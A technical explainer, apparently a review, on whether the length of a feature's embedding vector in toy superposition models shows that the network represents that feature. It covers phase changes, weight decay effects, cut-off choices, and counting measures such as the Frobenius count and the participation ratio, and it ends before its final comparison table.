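# Feature Embedding Norms as a Test of Whether a Compressed Network Represents a Feature

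## What does it mean for a compressed network to represent a feature?

A layer of a neural network holds a fixed number of values, called its dimensions. The input usually has many more properties worth tracking than the layer has dimensions. Researchers call these properties features, such as a floppy ear in a photograph or a mention of Martin Luther King in a text. When a network compresses many features into few dimensions, it may represent some and not others. Since 2022, a common way to tell which features it represents has been to measure the length of the vector it assigns to each one. A length near one means that the network represents the feature, and a length near zero means that it does not.

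The test comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper by researchers at the AI company Anthropic and at Harvard. Nobody has a list of the features inside a real language model, so nobody can check directly which ones it has kept. The researchers therefore invented the features themselves and trained a very small network on them.

### The network and its data

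The input has n features and the network has m hidden dimensions, with m smaller than n. The input x is a list of n numbers, and each coordinate x_i is one feature. Elhage and colleagues think of these numbers as the activity of an imaginary larger network in which every feature has its own neuron.

Each x_i is zero with probability S and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A feature's firing probability is the chance that it is non-zero, p = 1 − S. The paper is mostly about sparse features, which have a low firing probability, because natural features tend to be rare. For example, most positions in an image contain no horizontal edge. In most of the experiments, all features have the same S. Elhage and colleagues call the uniform distribution arbitrary and mention exponential and power-law distributions as equally natural choices.

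The network compresses the input and then tries to restore it:

h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The matrix W has m rows and n columns. Column i, written W_i, is the embedding vector of feature i in the hidden space. The hidden vector h is the sum of the embedding vectors of all active features, each multiplied by its feature's value. To read feature i back, the network takes the dot product of W_i with h, adds a bias b_i, and applies the ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero.

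The weights are tied, so the same matrix writes features into the hidden layer and reads them out, and it is clear which hidden direction belongs to which feature. For a feature that the network has dropped, the bias b_i can supply the feature's average value as a best guess. For the others, a slightly negative b_i can cut off small false signals. Elhage and colleagues also train a linear model, which has no ReLU, for comparison.

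Training adjusts W and b to make the following loss small:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x'_i)²

I_i is the importance of feature i, the weight of its error in the total. It models how some features matter more than others in real tasks. For example, detecting floppy ears helps a network sort dogs by breed more than detecting most other things would. The toy network just has to copy its input, so "representing" a feature here means only storing it and recovering it.

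### Three features in two dimensions

An example small enough to work out by hand shows what the columns of W do. In *Toy Models of Superposition: Simplified by Hand*, Sorensen tries several ways of fitting the input (0.2, 0.8, 0.6) into two dimensions, at first without bias or ReLU.

In the first example, the first two features each get their own axis, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the third gets the zero vector. The hidden vector is then (0.2, 0.8) and the output is (0.2, 0.8, 0), so the network recovers the first two features exactly and loses the third.

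Suppose instead that the third feature gets the vector (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the other two. The output becomes (0.5, 1.1, 0.8). The third output now receives a signal, but all three values are too high because each output also includes part of the signal from neighbouring features. This false signal, called interference, appears at one feature's output when another feature is active and their embedding vectors overlap, meaning their dot product is not zero.

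A better arrangement puts the second and third features on the same axis, pointing opposite ways, at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Elhage and colleagues call this an antipodal pair. It reconstructs the input above badly, because the second and third features mostly cancel, giving a hidden vector of (0.2, 0.2) and a raw output of (0.2, 0.2, −0.2). But if only the second feature is active, at 0.9, the raw output is (0, 0.9, −0.9), the ReLU turns the last value into zero, and the output matches the input exactly. Negative interference does no harm as long as only one of the pair is active, which is nearly always the case when features are sparse.

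Three features can also share the plane evenly. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out the case of three unit vectors at 120° to each other. Any two have a dot product of −1/2. If only one feature is active, with value t, the other two outputs receive −t/2, which the ReLU removes, so the network again copies the input exactly. If all three are active with the same value, the vectors add up to zero, and no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

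The antipodal pair and the triangle are both cases of superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has hidden dimensions by using overlapping vectors. Whether this helps depends on how sparse the features are. Elhage and colleagues trained the toy model on five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. With dense data (S = 0), the network kept only the two most important features, at right angles. At S = 0.8 it kept four, as two antipodal pairs, and at S = 0.9 it kept all five, as a pentagon.

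Saying that a network "kept two" or "kept four" features presupposes a way to tell kept features from dropped ones, and so does the idea of superposition. The paper's formal condition is that a representation is in superposition if the matrix WᵀW has no inverse. When W includes all n columns, every network with m smaller than n meets this condition, including the one that stores two features cleanly and drops the third, because the rank of WᵀW is at most m (own calculation). The condition is informative only after the dropped columns are removed from W, which requires knowing which columns those are.

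### The norm as the test

Elhage and colleagues introduce the norm to visualize their results. They first display the whole features-by-features matrix WᵀW as a coloured grid. To show superposition more directly, they then ask how many features the network has learned to represent. They write that whether the network represents a given feature is "determined by" the length of the feature's column W_i, which is the norm ‖W_i‖, written s_i from here on. According to a caption, the norm should be about 1 for a fully represented feature and zero for one that the network does not represent.

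The original statement gives no cut-off, and the word "fully" leaves room for features that are represented in part. It is also unclear whether the statement is a definition or a claim about what the network can return at its output. As a definition, it cannot be false, because being represented just means having a long enough embedding vector. Most later disputes about the test concern the second reading, under which the statement can be false.

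The two readings agree when s_i is exactly zero. The hidden vector then doesn't depend on x_i, and output i is a constant set by the bias. Because the features in these data are independent, the other features contain no information about x_i either, so no decoder could recover it from h. The interpretation is less clear when the norm is near one. The set-up doesn't limit a column's length to one, and trained norms settle near that value because of the tied weights and the loss.

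The length of a feature's embedding is at least a sensible property to look at, because it doesn't depend on the axes of the hidden space, and those axes have no meaning of their own in this model. Rotating the hidden space changes the individual entries of W but leaves WᵀW the same, so the network behaves identically. The squared norms are the diagonal entries of WᵀW, so they stay the same too.

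### The first use: twenty features in five dimensions

Elhage and colleagues first used the norm on a network with n = 20 and m = 5. They set the importance of feature i to 0.7 to the power i, so each feature is 70% as important as the one before it, and the last is roughly a thousandth as important as the first (own calculation). They then trained the linear model and several ReLU models, varying the sparsity of the data across the ReLU models, and plotted each feature's norm as the length of a bar.

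The linear model keeps the five most important features and drops the other fifteen. If training goes well, this solution does not depend on sparsity. It resembles principal component analysis, the standard statistical method for summarising data in a few directions. The ReLU model does the same when the data is dense. WᵀW is then an identity matrix for the top five features and zero elsewhere. The bias is zero for each kept feature. For each dropped feature, it is the feature's average value, which is 0.5 when every feature is always active.

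As the data get sparser, more of the bars rise above zero. The extra features appear in antipodal pairs, starting among the less important ones, while the most important features at first keep their own dimensions. In the sparsest runs, even those share dimensions. An interactive copy of the experiment, *Toy Model of Superposition*, offers firing probabilities from 1, where all twenty features are active in every input, down to 0.001, where only about one input in fifty has any active features (own calculation).

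The pattern also seems to hold with more features and dimensions. When Elhage and colleagues used 80 features in 20 dimensions and made importance fall more slowly, as 0.9 to the power i, they got what they describe as essentially a rescaled version of the same plot.

### What the colour of the bars adds

The norm of W_i depends on that column alone, so it cannot show whether other features lie along the same direction. For this reason the plot has a second measure, shown as the colour of each bar:

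Σ_{j≠i} (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

Here Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length one. The sum records how strongly all the other embedding vectors project onto the direction of feature i. It is zero if they are all at right angles to it. At one or more, as Elhage and colleagues explain, some group of other features can activate that direction as strongly as feature i does. Applied to the arrangements in two dimensions from above, the two measures give these values (own calculation):

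| Arrangement of three features | Norms | Projection of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Third feature dropped | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, undefined |
| Third feature at (0.5, 0.5) | 1, 1, 0.71 | 0.25, 0.25, 1 |
| Second and third antipodal | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Triangle, 120° apart | 1, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |

The norms don't distinguish the last two arrangements, even though the first feature has a dimension to itself in only one of them. The second measure distinguishes them, but squaring removes the sign. The third feature scores 1 both at (0.5, 0.5) and in the antipodal pair, yet the two arrangements give different outputs. If only the second feature is active, at 0.9, the third output is a false 0.45 in the (0.5, 0.5) arrangement and zero in the antipodal one.

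### Why anyone wants a count

If each feature is either represented or not, we can count the features a network holds using only its weights. Elhage and colleagues cared about such counts because they hoped that interpretability could one day support claims that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive, and thought that being able to list every feature in the model would be a large step towards that. They suggest showing that features for bad behaviour play no part in particular computations, which also requires a complete list. Claiming that a model has no feature for deception would probably not be useful, since they expect any model that has to represent the world to represent bad behaviour as well.

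Researchers still use the norm in this way. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, rebuilt the toy model with 32 features, 8 dimensions, S = 0.95 and decaying importance. The column norms of the ten least important features shrank to nearly zero, and he counts the other 22 features as represented. A replication in *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) found 16 to 17 represented features in five dimensions and 41 to 46 in twenty. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, use 10,000 equally important features, of which about 50 are active at a time. They also treat a feature as unrepresented when its norm is zero or close to it, but they count represented features with a formula that needs no cut-off.

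Few alternatives are computed from the weights. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) measures superposition from a network's activations. The only weight-based measure available for comparison on the toy model was the sum of the squared norms divided by the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues introduced that sum for networks whose features are all equally important.

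## Why do norms end up near one or near zero?

Because the toy model's weights are tied, a feature passes through its own embedding vector twice, once on the way in and once on the way out. Suppose that feature i is the only active one. The hidden vector is then x_i W_i, and taking its dot product with W_i multiplies x_i by the squared length of W_i:

x'_i = ReLU(s_i² x_i + b_i)

The squared norm is therefore the gain, the factor by which the network multiplies a feature's value to produce that feature's output. With zero bias, a gain of 1 copies the value exactly and a gain of 0 erases it. Between 0 and 1, the norm overstates how much of the value gets through, because halving the norm cuts the signal to a quarter. The table gives the gain for several norms and the share of the feature's squared error that remains, (1 − s_i²)², when the feature is active alone (own calculation).

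| Norm | Gain | Squared error remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 4% |
| 0.71 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 83% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 98% |

Represented features have norms near one only because the toy model's weights are tied, meaning it uses the same weights for writing and reading. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) studies networks that also learn to reproduce their input but have separate weights for writing and reading. In the smallest case, with one input and one hidden unit, the network copies its input perfectly whenever the product of the two weights is one. A writing weight of 0.1 and a reading weight of 10 work as well as two weights of 1. In the toy model the two weights are equal, so their product can be one only if the norm is one. If the bias is negative, a norm somewhat above one can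 make up for what the bias subtracts.

This explains what a norm of one or zero does, but not why training should prefer these two values to something in between.

### Feature benefit and interference

Elhage and colleagues answer by splitting the loss into two parts. For the linear model, they adapt an earlier result on linear networks, which assumes normally distributed inputs, and get

L ~ Σ_i I_i (1 − s_i²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_j · W_i)²

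The first part of the loss, feature benefit, is largest when a feature's norm is zero and vanishes when the norm is one, so minimizing it pushes every norm towards one. The second part, interference, grows when two embedding vectors overlap. If there were as many dimensions as features, the network could make all the vectors perpendicular with a norm of one, and both parts would be zero. This is impossible with fewer dimensions than features.

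A linear network with more features than hidden dimensions always drops some of them. With two equally important features and one hidden dimension, dropping the second feature adds 1 to the loss in feature benefit. Keeping both at length one, pointing opposite ways, adds nothing in feature benefit but 2 in interference, because each feature disturbs the other (own calculation). Elhage and colleagues note that, in general, a linear model never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

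The ReLU changes the second part. When features are sparse, most inputs that contain anything contain just one active feature, and on those inputs the loss is

L_1 = Σ_i I_i ∫ (x_i − ReLU(s_i² x_i + b_i))² dx_i + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ∫ ReLU(W_j · W_i x_i + b_j)² dx_i

with each integral running from 0 to 1. The ReLU removes negative interference here, as in the antipodal pair, and a small negative bias removes slight positive interference. What remains comes mostly from inputs in which two or more features are active together.

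Sparsity favours keeping features. A given feature is active with probability p, but two given features are both active with probability p². Halving p therefore halves the loss from dropping a feature and quarters the loss from a collision between two features (own calculation).

Elhage and colleagues also compare the network to the Thomson problem in physics, which is to find how electrons arrange themselves on a sphere when they repel each other. That comparison assumes that some features have norm one and the rest have norm zero, so it helps explain where the kept vectors point but can't explain why the norms take those values.

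### Two features in one dimension

The smallest network with more features than hidden dimensions has two features and one hidden dimension, so W is a pair of numbers. Let both features be equally important and independent, each active with probability p and uniform between 0 and 1 when active. The losses below are this report's own calculations for the configurations that Elhage and colleagues compare.

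With W = [1, 0], the network copies the first feature and drops the second. The bias supplies the second feature's average value, p/2, so the remaining error is the variance of the feature:

cost of dropping = p/3 − p²/4

With W = [1, −1] and zero biases, the hidden value is x_1 − x_2. If only one feature is active, the network reproduces the input exactly. If both are active, the output for the larger one is the difference between them, and the output for the smaller one is zero. Both outputs are then wrong by the smaller of the two values. For two uniform values, the square of the smaller one averages 1/6, so the two errors add up to 1/3. This happens with probability p²:

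cost of keeping both = p²/3

| Firing probability p | Cost of dropping the second | Cost of keeping both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 4/7 (about 0.57) | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 0.3 | 0.078 | 0.030 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

The two losses are equal at p = 4/7. Dropping the second feature gives the lower loss only when p is above this value. At p = 0.01, dropping it gives about a hundred times the loss of keeping both.

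If the second feature has importance I, with I at most 1, dropping it costs only I(p/3 − p²/4). Keeping both costs (1 + I)p²/6, because a collision also damages the first feature, which still counts in full. These are equal at

p = 4I / (2 + 5I)

For I = 0.1, the crossing is at p = 0.16, so a less important feature has to be rarer before it is worth keeping. If the second feature is more important than the first, the network instead drops the first feature when the data are dense. The crossing is then at p = 4/(5 + 2I), which is also 0.16 for I = 10.

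In these configurations, the second feature's norm is either 0 or 1. As p falls past the crossing, the best configuration changes, and the norm jumps from one value to the other.

### Does the jump occur in trained networks?

Elhage and colleagues checked this by training networks of this size. They varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 and the firing probability from 1 down to 0.01. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the others. They coloured each point by the second feature's norm and by whether it shared its direction with the first. Beside this plot they drew a theoretical diagram showing which fixed configuration had the lowest loss.

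Both diagrams have one region where the network drops the second feature, one where it keeps both features, and one where it keeps only the second. The boundaries between these regions look sharp. In the theoretical diagram, Elhage and colleagues could confirm a first-order phase change, meaning that the loss curves of two configurations cross and the slope of the lowest achievable loss changes abruptly. They drew similar diagrams for three features in two dimensions, but the theoretical version left out the arrangement in which all three features share the plane.

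The theory makes the jump look cleaner than it is, because it allows only weights of 0, 1 and −1. For I = 0.1, suppose the second weight can take any length, while the first stays at 1 and the biases of the kept pair stay at zero. At p = 0.16, the best length for the second vector is about 0.84, because a shorter second vector disturbs the more important first feature less. The crossing moves to about p = 0.17, where the norm jumps from 0 to about 0.81 (own calculation). Freeing the other weights and biases would shift these numbers again. The norm still jumps, but not necessarily to exactly one.

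The same kind of jump occurs in a larger arrangement. Elhage and colleagues trained five equally important features in two dimensions with a firing probability of 0.05, which gives a regular pentagon. They then made one feature rarer. At first the other four moved towards it, leaving it less space. When it became rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two antipodal pairs, with the rare feature at zero. The loss curves of the two shapes cross at this point, so the collapse is also a first-order change.

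Gradient descent often failed to find the better of the two shapes, so Elhage and colleagues had to train each of these networks several times and keep the result with the lowest loss. If a feature has norm zero in a single trained network, a better solution may therefore still represent it.

### Ten thousand identical features

In these experiments, the dropped feature was usually less important or rarer than the others. Guo and colleagues show that norms also split into two groups when all features are identical. In their main experiments, each of the 10,000 features fires with probability 0.005, and active values are uniform between 0 and 2. They vary only the number of hidden dimensions m, which they call the width.

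The training method rules out two other explanations for small norms. Every embedding vector started with length one and a random direction, so a norm near zero can't be left over from a small starting value. The training algorithm, Adam, ran without weight decay, which would have shrunk all weights a little at every step. The reconstruction loss must therefore have shrunk any norm that ended near zero. Training lasted 30,000 steps, and extending it to 50,000 did not change the results.

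In narrow networks, the features split into a group with norms of order one and a group with norms close to zero. Within each group the norms are nearly equal, and the biases split in the same way. Nothing in the data favors dropping one feature over another, so which features the network drops presumably depends on the random starting directions and training samples. More features join the first group as the width grows, and above a critical width all 10,000 features have appreciable norms.

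Guo and colleagues describe a continuous phase transition in the fraction of features represented, which they calculate with the participation ratio and which rises smoothly to one. Individual norms still fall into two separate groups until the fraction reaches one, so this is consistent with the first-order change in the small networks.

Even a narrow network represents more features than it has dimensions. Guo and colleagues prove that representing only m features is never optimal for rare, independent features of this kind. Starting from m perpendicular vectors, the network can add another feature as the opposite of an existing one. As in the two-feature calculation, this removes error proportional to p and adds error proportional to p².

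### What sets the critical width

Guo and colleagues explain the transition by comparing what a feature costs when the network drops it with what it costs when the network keeps it. Let E be the mean number of active features, v̄ the mean value of an active feature and σ_v² the variance of that value. Dropping a feature costs

(v̄² + σ_v²) E/n − v̄² E²/n²

This is the variance of the feature, as in the two-feature case, and it does not depend on the width.

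The cost of keeping a feature comes from interference. With 50 features active at once, the false signals at each output add up to something like random noise, which Guo and colleagues approximate by a normal distribution. The vectors can't avoid overlapping, because there are far more of them than dimensions. For a network much narrower than n, the smallest possible noise variance is about E(v̄² + σ_v²)/m. To keep the many inactive outputs silent, the network sets negative biases several times as large as the typical noise, and these biases reduce accuracy on the active features. When the network represents all features, the resulting cost per feature is approximately

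(2σ_v² E² / nm) · log(n/E)

This loss falls as the width grows, and the two losses are equal at a critical width of order E·log(n/E). Compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements, gives the same form for the number of measurements needed.

In the main experiment, dropping a feature adds about 0.0066 to the loss and keeping it adds about 0.88/m, so the two are equal at a width m of about 133 (own calculation). But keeping one more feature also adds noise to all the others. In an appendix, Guo and colleagues show that including this effect doubles the critical width, which gives about 265 here (own calculation). Their plots of fully representing networks with these settings start at a width of 350. The formula is meant for very large systems, so it gives the right scale but not an exact threshold. The more detailed numerical version of the theory matches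 the measured boundary well across different widths and numbers of active features.

### Why not shorten every vector a little?

Guo and colleagues assume two groups of features in their theory because they see them in the trained networks, but their equations also suggest why giving all 10,000 identical features the same shorter vector fails (own calculation).

If every vector shrinks to half its length, each feature's signal falls to a quarter. The interference between two features is proportional to the product of their norms, so it also falls to a quarter, and the signal is no easier to distinguish from the noise. Dropping half of the features does help, because only about 25 of the active features then contribute to the hidden vector, which roughly halves the noise variance at each remaining output.

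Shortening one feature's vector while the others stay at length one makes that feature harder to distinguish from noise. Halving the length cuts the feature's own signal to a quarter but the noise at its output only to half. The shortened vector still interferes with the other features, though less than before. An intermediate length therefore causes some interference and adds little accuracy, which favours either keeping the feature at full length or dropping it.

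Guo and colleagues also trained networks in which all norms had to be equal. Above the critical width, these had nearly the same loss and the same norms as the unrestricted networks, as expected if full representation gives every feature the same norm. The restricted networks have no transition because they can't drop individual features.

### When features differ in frequency

Features in real networks are unlikely to be equally frequent, and norms do not always form two groups when frequencies differ. Guo and colleagues made the firing probability of the feature with rank i proportional to i^−ε. For small ε, the norms in narrow networks still form two groups, and these networks tend to represent the more frequent features. The transition to full representation also still occurs, at a larger width. Among the represented features, norms now vary with frequency.

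As ε grows, the groups move closer together. Guo and colleagues find that the transition stays well defined up to about ε = 1. At ε = 2, with one feature active on average, the groups merge even in narrow networks. Norms then vary continuously with rank, and they write that the features can no longer be divided into represented and unrepresented ones. Feature frequencies at ε = 2 are extremely uneven, with the most common feature active in about 61% of inputs and the hundredth in about 0.006% (own calculation).

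To study features that tend to become active together, Guo and colleagues varied how much the number of active features changes between inputs, keeping the mean fixed. Within the range they tested, norms still fell into two groups, near one and near zero, and greater variation only raised the critical width. They expect different behaviour in extreme cases. For example, if all features always become active together, a single vector is enough to record whether they are active.

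### How a weight penalty produces intermediate norms

A penalty on large weights can produce intermediate norms even for a feature that has a dimension to itself. Suppose that training adds λs² to the loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Take a single feature of importance one, with no interference and no bias, and let v be its value when it is active. Its expected cost is

p·E[v²]·(1 − s²)² + λs²

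where E[v²] is the average of v². The cost is lowest at

s² = 1 − λ / (2p·E[v²])

or at s² = 0 if this expression is negative (own calculation). For values uniform between 0 and 1, E[v²] is 1/3. With λ = 0.01, the formula gives these norms:

| Firing probability p | Gain | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.016 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
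| 0.015 | 0 | 0 |

Here the norm falls continuously to zero. The penalty is the same for every feature, but the benefit of representing a feature is proportional to how often it occurs, so the norms of rare features shrink more. For a feature whose importance isn't one, p in the formula becomes p times the importance. In such a network, two features that each have their own dimension can have norms of 0.92 and 0.5 just because the second is five times rarer.

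Kunin and colleagues prove a similar result for linear networks with separate writing and reading weights. With one input and a penalty on both weights, the gain becomes 1 − λ/x², where x² is the squared size of the input. Once λ exceeds x², the only minimum is at zero, and the network loses the input completely. They also show that wherever the gradient is zero, the reading matrix is the transpose of the writing matrix, so the penalty ties the weights even when the network's design does not require it.

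The cut-off also appears in networks with a ReLU in the hidden layer. Nguyen (2021), in *Analysis of feature learning in weight-tied autoencoders via the mean field lens*, studies such networks with tied weights, normally distributed data and many more neurons than inputs. The network learns each direction of the data according to its strength, Σ², which depends on how much the data vary along it. The direction's gain approaches 1 − 2λ/Σ², or zero if Σ² is below 2λ. The network has more neurons than inputs, so it can't be dropping the weak directions for lack of space.

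The blog post *Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization* adds the penalty to the experiment with two features in one dimension, without biases. As the penalty and sparsity increase, a new region appears in the phase diagram where the network encodes neither feature. The theoretical diagram compares only weights of 0, 1 and −1, and it only roughly matches the trained networks, perhaps partly because it rules out intermediate norms. If the isolated feature in the table must have a norm of one or zero, zero is better once p falls below 0.03, but if the norm can take any value, the best solution keeps a shortened vector until p falls to 0.015 (own calculation).

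These numbers don't carry over directly to networks trained with AdamW, a widely used version of Adam. Adam rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, and a penalty in the loss would be rescaled too. AdamW instead shrinks the weights in a separate step that isn't rescaled. This changes the balance between learning and shrinking, so λ in the formula does not correspond to AdamW's decay setting. Weight decay still has a strong effect on norms in the toy model, and *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) uses it to control how many features the network represents.

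### Small norms from short training

Even without a penalty, a norm may be small because training stopped too early. In Nguyen's networks without a penalty, the weights for every direction eventually reach full size, but those for strong directions grow faster. One simulation had 60 directions with a strength of 1.3 and 140 with a strength of 0.1. After about 500 training steps, the network reconstructed the strong directions, but the weights for the weak ones were still small and needed further training to reach full size.

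A similar delay affects rare features in the toy model. For an isolated feature without bias, plain gradient descent increases a small norm at a rate proportional to the norm and to p·E[v²]. A feature that is ten times rarer than another with the same small starting norm therefore takes ten times as long to reach a given norm (own calculation). Until then, its norm looks like that of a dropped feature. Training for longer can distinguish the two cases, because the norm will keep growing if the network is still learning the feature.

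## Where should the line be drawn between represented and not represented?

Elhage and colleagues give no cut-off for the norm, so anyone counting represented features has to choose one, and researchers have chosen very different ones. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore call a feature represented if its norm is above 1/2. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) requires a norm of at least 0.01. Bal sets the cut-off at a squared norm of 0.1, which is a norm of about 0.32.

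Two formulas need no cut-off because they combine the norms of all features into one number. The Frobenius count is the sum of the squared norms. The participation ratio is the square of that sum, divided by the sum of the fourth powers of the norms.

| Rule | Used by | Gain at the line | Author's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm near 1 or near 0, no cut-off | Elhage and colleagues | none | The norm shows which features the network has learned |
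| Norm above 1/2 | Liu, Liu and Gore | 0.25 | Norms cluster near 0 and 1 |
| Norm of at least 0.01 | Elimadi | 0.0001 | Follows Elhage and colleagues |
| Squared norm of at least 0.1, checked only for some features | Bal | 0.1 | Separates dropped features from features that share their space with many others |
| Frobenius count | Elhage and colleagues | none | Each squared norm is near 1 or 0, and the sum does not depend on the basis |
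| Participation ratio | Guo and colleagues | none | Counts vectors of appreciable length and ignores those near zero |

Elimadi's reason does not explain his number, since Elhage and colleagues never state a cut-off.

### What the cut-offs ask of a feature

The cut-offs differ more in output than in norm, because the gain is the square of the norm. When active alone, a feature with a norm of 1/2 is returned at a quarter of its value, while one with a norm of 0.01 is returned at one ten-thousandth, which leaves 99.98% of its squared error (own calculation). Elimadi's rule therefore counts features as represented even when the network returns almost none of their value. The rule is suitable for checking whether training has removed a feature's vector altogether, but it doesn't test whether the output is useful.

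A cut-off could also be based on how well the output reproduces a feature. If the network must output at least half of a represented feature's value, the feature's norm must be at least 0.71. If the network must remove at least half of the feature's squared error, the norm must be at least 0.54 (own calculation). Liu, Liu and Gore's cut-off of 1/2 is close to the second value, but they chose it based on where the norms in their networks lay.

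It also matters whether a threshold applies to the norm or to its square, because a threshold of 0.1 corresponds to a gain of 0.1 for the squared norm but only 0.01 for the norm.

### The evidence for a cut at one half

Liu, Liu and Gore trained toy models with n = 1,000 features and six widths, from m = 10 to m = 100. On average, one feature was active per input, and each active feature's value was drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. As in Guo and colleagues' experiments, the firing probability at rank i was proportional to i^−ε. Liu, Liu and Gore used 17 values of ε from 0 to 2.

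They also varied the weight decay, in ten steps from −1 to 1. Positive weight decay shrinks the embedding vectors. In their version, negative weight decay pulls each norm towards one, lengthening shorter vectors and shortening longer ones.

At a weight decay of 0.55, the norms lay close to 0 or close to 1 for all the widths and frequency distributions. With so few norms in between, a cut at 0.4 or 0.6 would give nearly the same count as a cut at 1/2. At −0.55, all the norms were near 1, so every feature passed. (Within this second group, Liu, Liu and Gore draw another line at a norm of 1 to separate strongly from weakly represented features.)

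The share of features with a norm above 1/2, which count as represented, rose from about m/n to about 1 as weight decay fell. For m = 100, the number of represented features rose from about 100 to all 1,000. Larger networks with 10,240 features behaved the same way at the two settings the researchers tried, 0.1 and −1.

Strong weight decay can also remove features that the network has room for. With weight decay near 1 and ε above 1, some networks represented fewer than m features. The networks closest to the ideal of m cleanly stored features had a weight decay of about 0.5.

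These experiments support 1/2 as a cut-off for networks trained this way. They are weaker evidence that a norm above 1/2 reflects what the network has learned, because negative weight decay pulls every norm towards one whether or not the feature is useful. At ε = 2, the rarest feature is active only about 25 times in the 41 million inputs of a training run (own calculation), yet its norm still ends up near one, probably with much of that length due to weight decay. Weight decay alone does not explain the empty gap between high and low norms, since Guo and colleagues found two groups of norms without using it.

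### Does the count predict the loss?

Liu, Liu and Gore also compared the count with how well the network reconstructs its input. Suppose that the network copies every represented feature perfectly and returns zero for all the others. If k features are represented and they are the k most frequent ones, the loss is

L = (4/3) Σ_{i>k} p_i

The sum runs over the firing probabilities of the unrepresented features, and 4/3 is the average squared value of an active feature. For example, with ε = 1 and the 100 most frequent of 1,000 features represented, the formula gives a loss of 0.41 (own calculation).

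With positive weight decay, the measured losses were close to this prediction, which Liu, Liu and Gore computed with an integral instead of the sum. The losses were slightly higher than predicted, which the three researchers attribute to networks not learning exactly the most frequent features. In these networks, the norm test therefore agrees with the output. This agreement supports the rough size of the count more than the exact cut-off, because raising the count in the example from 100 to 110 would lower the predicted loss only from 0.41 to 0.39 (own calculation).

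With negative weight decay, all features pass the norm test, so the predicted loss is almost zero, but the measured loss is not. Most of the measured loss comes from overlaps between embedding vectors, which the count doesn't include. The count also no longer depends on the width. Unless the frequencies are very uneven, the loss in these networks falls roughly in proportion to 1/m, so a network with 100 dimensions has about a tenth of the loss of a network with 10 (own calculation). The norm test gives about 1,000 represented features for both.

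### The Frobenius count

Elhage and colleagues introduced the Frobenius count for networks with n = 400 equally important and equally sparse features and m = 30 dimensions. Its name comes from the Frobenius norm of a matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

‖W‖_F² = Σ_i s_i²

If every squared norm is close to 1 or 0, each represented feature adds about 1 to the sum and each dropped feature adds about 0. Dividing the number of hidden dimensions by the count gives the average number of dimensions per feature:

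D* = m / ‖W‖_F²

Elhage and colleagues plotted D* against sparsity and found that it stays near 1 over one wide range and near 1/2 over another. At 1/2, the features form antipodal pairs, with each pair sharing one dimension, so a network with 30 dimensions has a Frobenius count of 60.

They also use the sum because it doesn't depend on the basis, which matters when the data are dense. A feature then no longer stands out as a special direction in the input, and the network can store 30 arbitrary mixtures of the 400 features instead of 30 single features. If it spreads these mixtures evenly over all features, each squared norm is 30/400 = 0.075 and each norm is about 0.27. This arrangement reconstructs the input as well as one that stores 30 single features and drops the rest, and the Frobenius count is 30 in both cases. In the even arrangement, though, a cut at 1/2 counts no features as represented,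 a cut at 0.01 counts all 400, and the participation ratio is also 400 (own calculation).

The Frobenius count is less reliable when represented features have norms other than one. Bal trained a network with 160 features in 20 dimensions at S = 0.99 and found an average squared norm of about 1.40. The Frobenius count is then 224, more than the 160 features that exist. D* is 0.09 dimensions per feature, below the minimum possible value of 0.125 (20 dimensions divided by 160 features; own calculation).

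Some researchers use the inverse of D*, ‖W‖_F²/m, as a measure of superposition. Elimadi uses it alongside his cut-off of 0.01. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* cautions that Elhage and colleagues did not intend it as a general measure.

### The participation ratio

Guo and colleagues count represented features with the participation ratio:

r = (Σ_i s_i²)² / Σ_i s_i⁴

If k features have the same norm and all the others have norm zero, r is exactly k, whatever the shared norm is. In general, r lies between 1 and n. It can also be written as

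r = n / (1 + c²)

where c is the standard deviation of all n squared norms divided by their mean (own calculation). The participation ratio therefore measures how equal the squared norms are. Multiplying every norm by 1.2 raises the Frobenius count by 44% and leaves r unchanged. In Bal's network with 160 features, where the configuration is highly symmetric, r would be close to 160.

The same property can mislead, because a network in which every feature has a norm of 0.01 has the same participation ratio, n, as one in which every feature has a norm of 1. The Frobenius count differs between the two, so it is useful to report it as well.

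Unequal norms among represented features lower r. If half the features have a norm of 1 and the other half a norm of 0.8, r is about 95% of n, even though none of the vectors is short (own calculation). An r/n of 0.95 therefore does not by itself mean that the network has dropped one feature in twenty. This matters when features have different firing probabilities. Guo and colleagues still use r/n to locate the change from partial to full representation in such networks, because its behaviour still changes abruptly there.

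### Ten features counted six ways

Suppose a network has ten features, four with a norm of 1, two with a norm of 0.6 and four with a norm of 0.05. The table shows how many features count as represented under each rule, for this network and for two variations (own calculation). In the first variation, the two middle features have a norm of 0.49 instead of 0.6. In the second, six features have a norm of 1 and the other four have a norm of 0.

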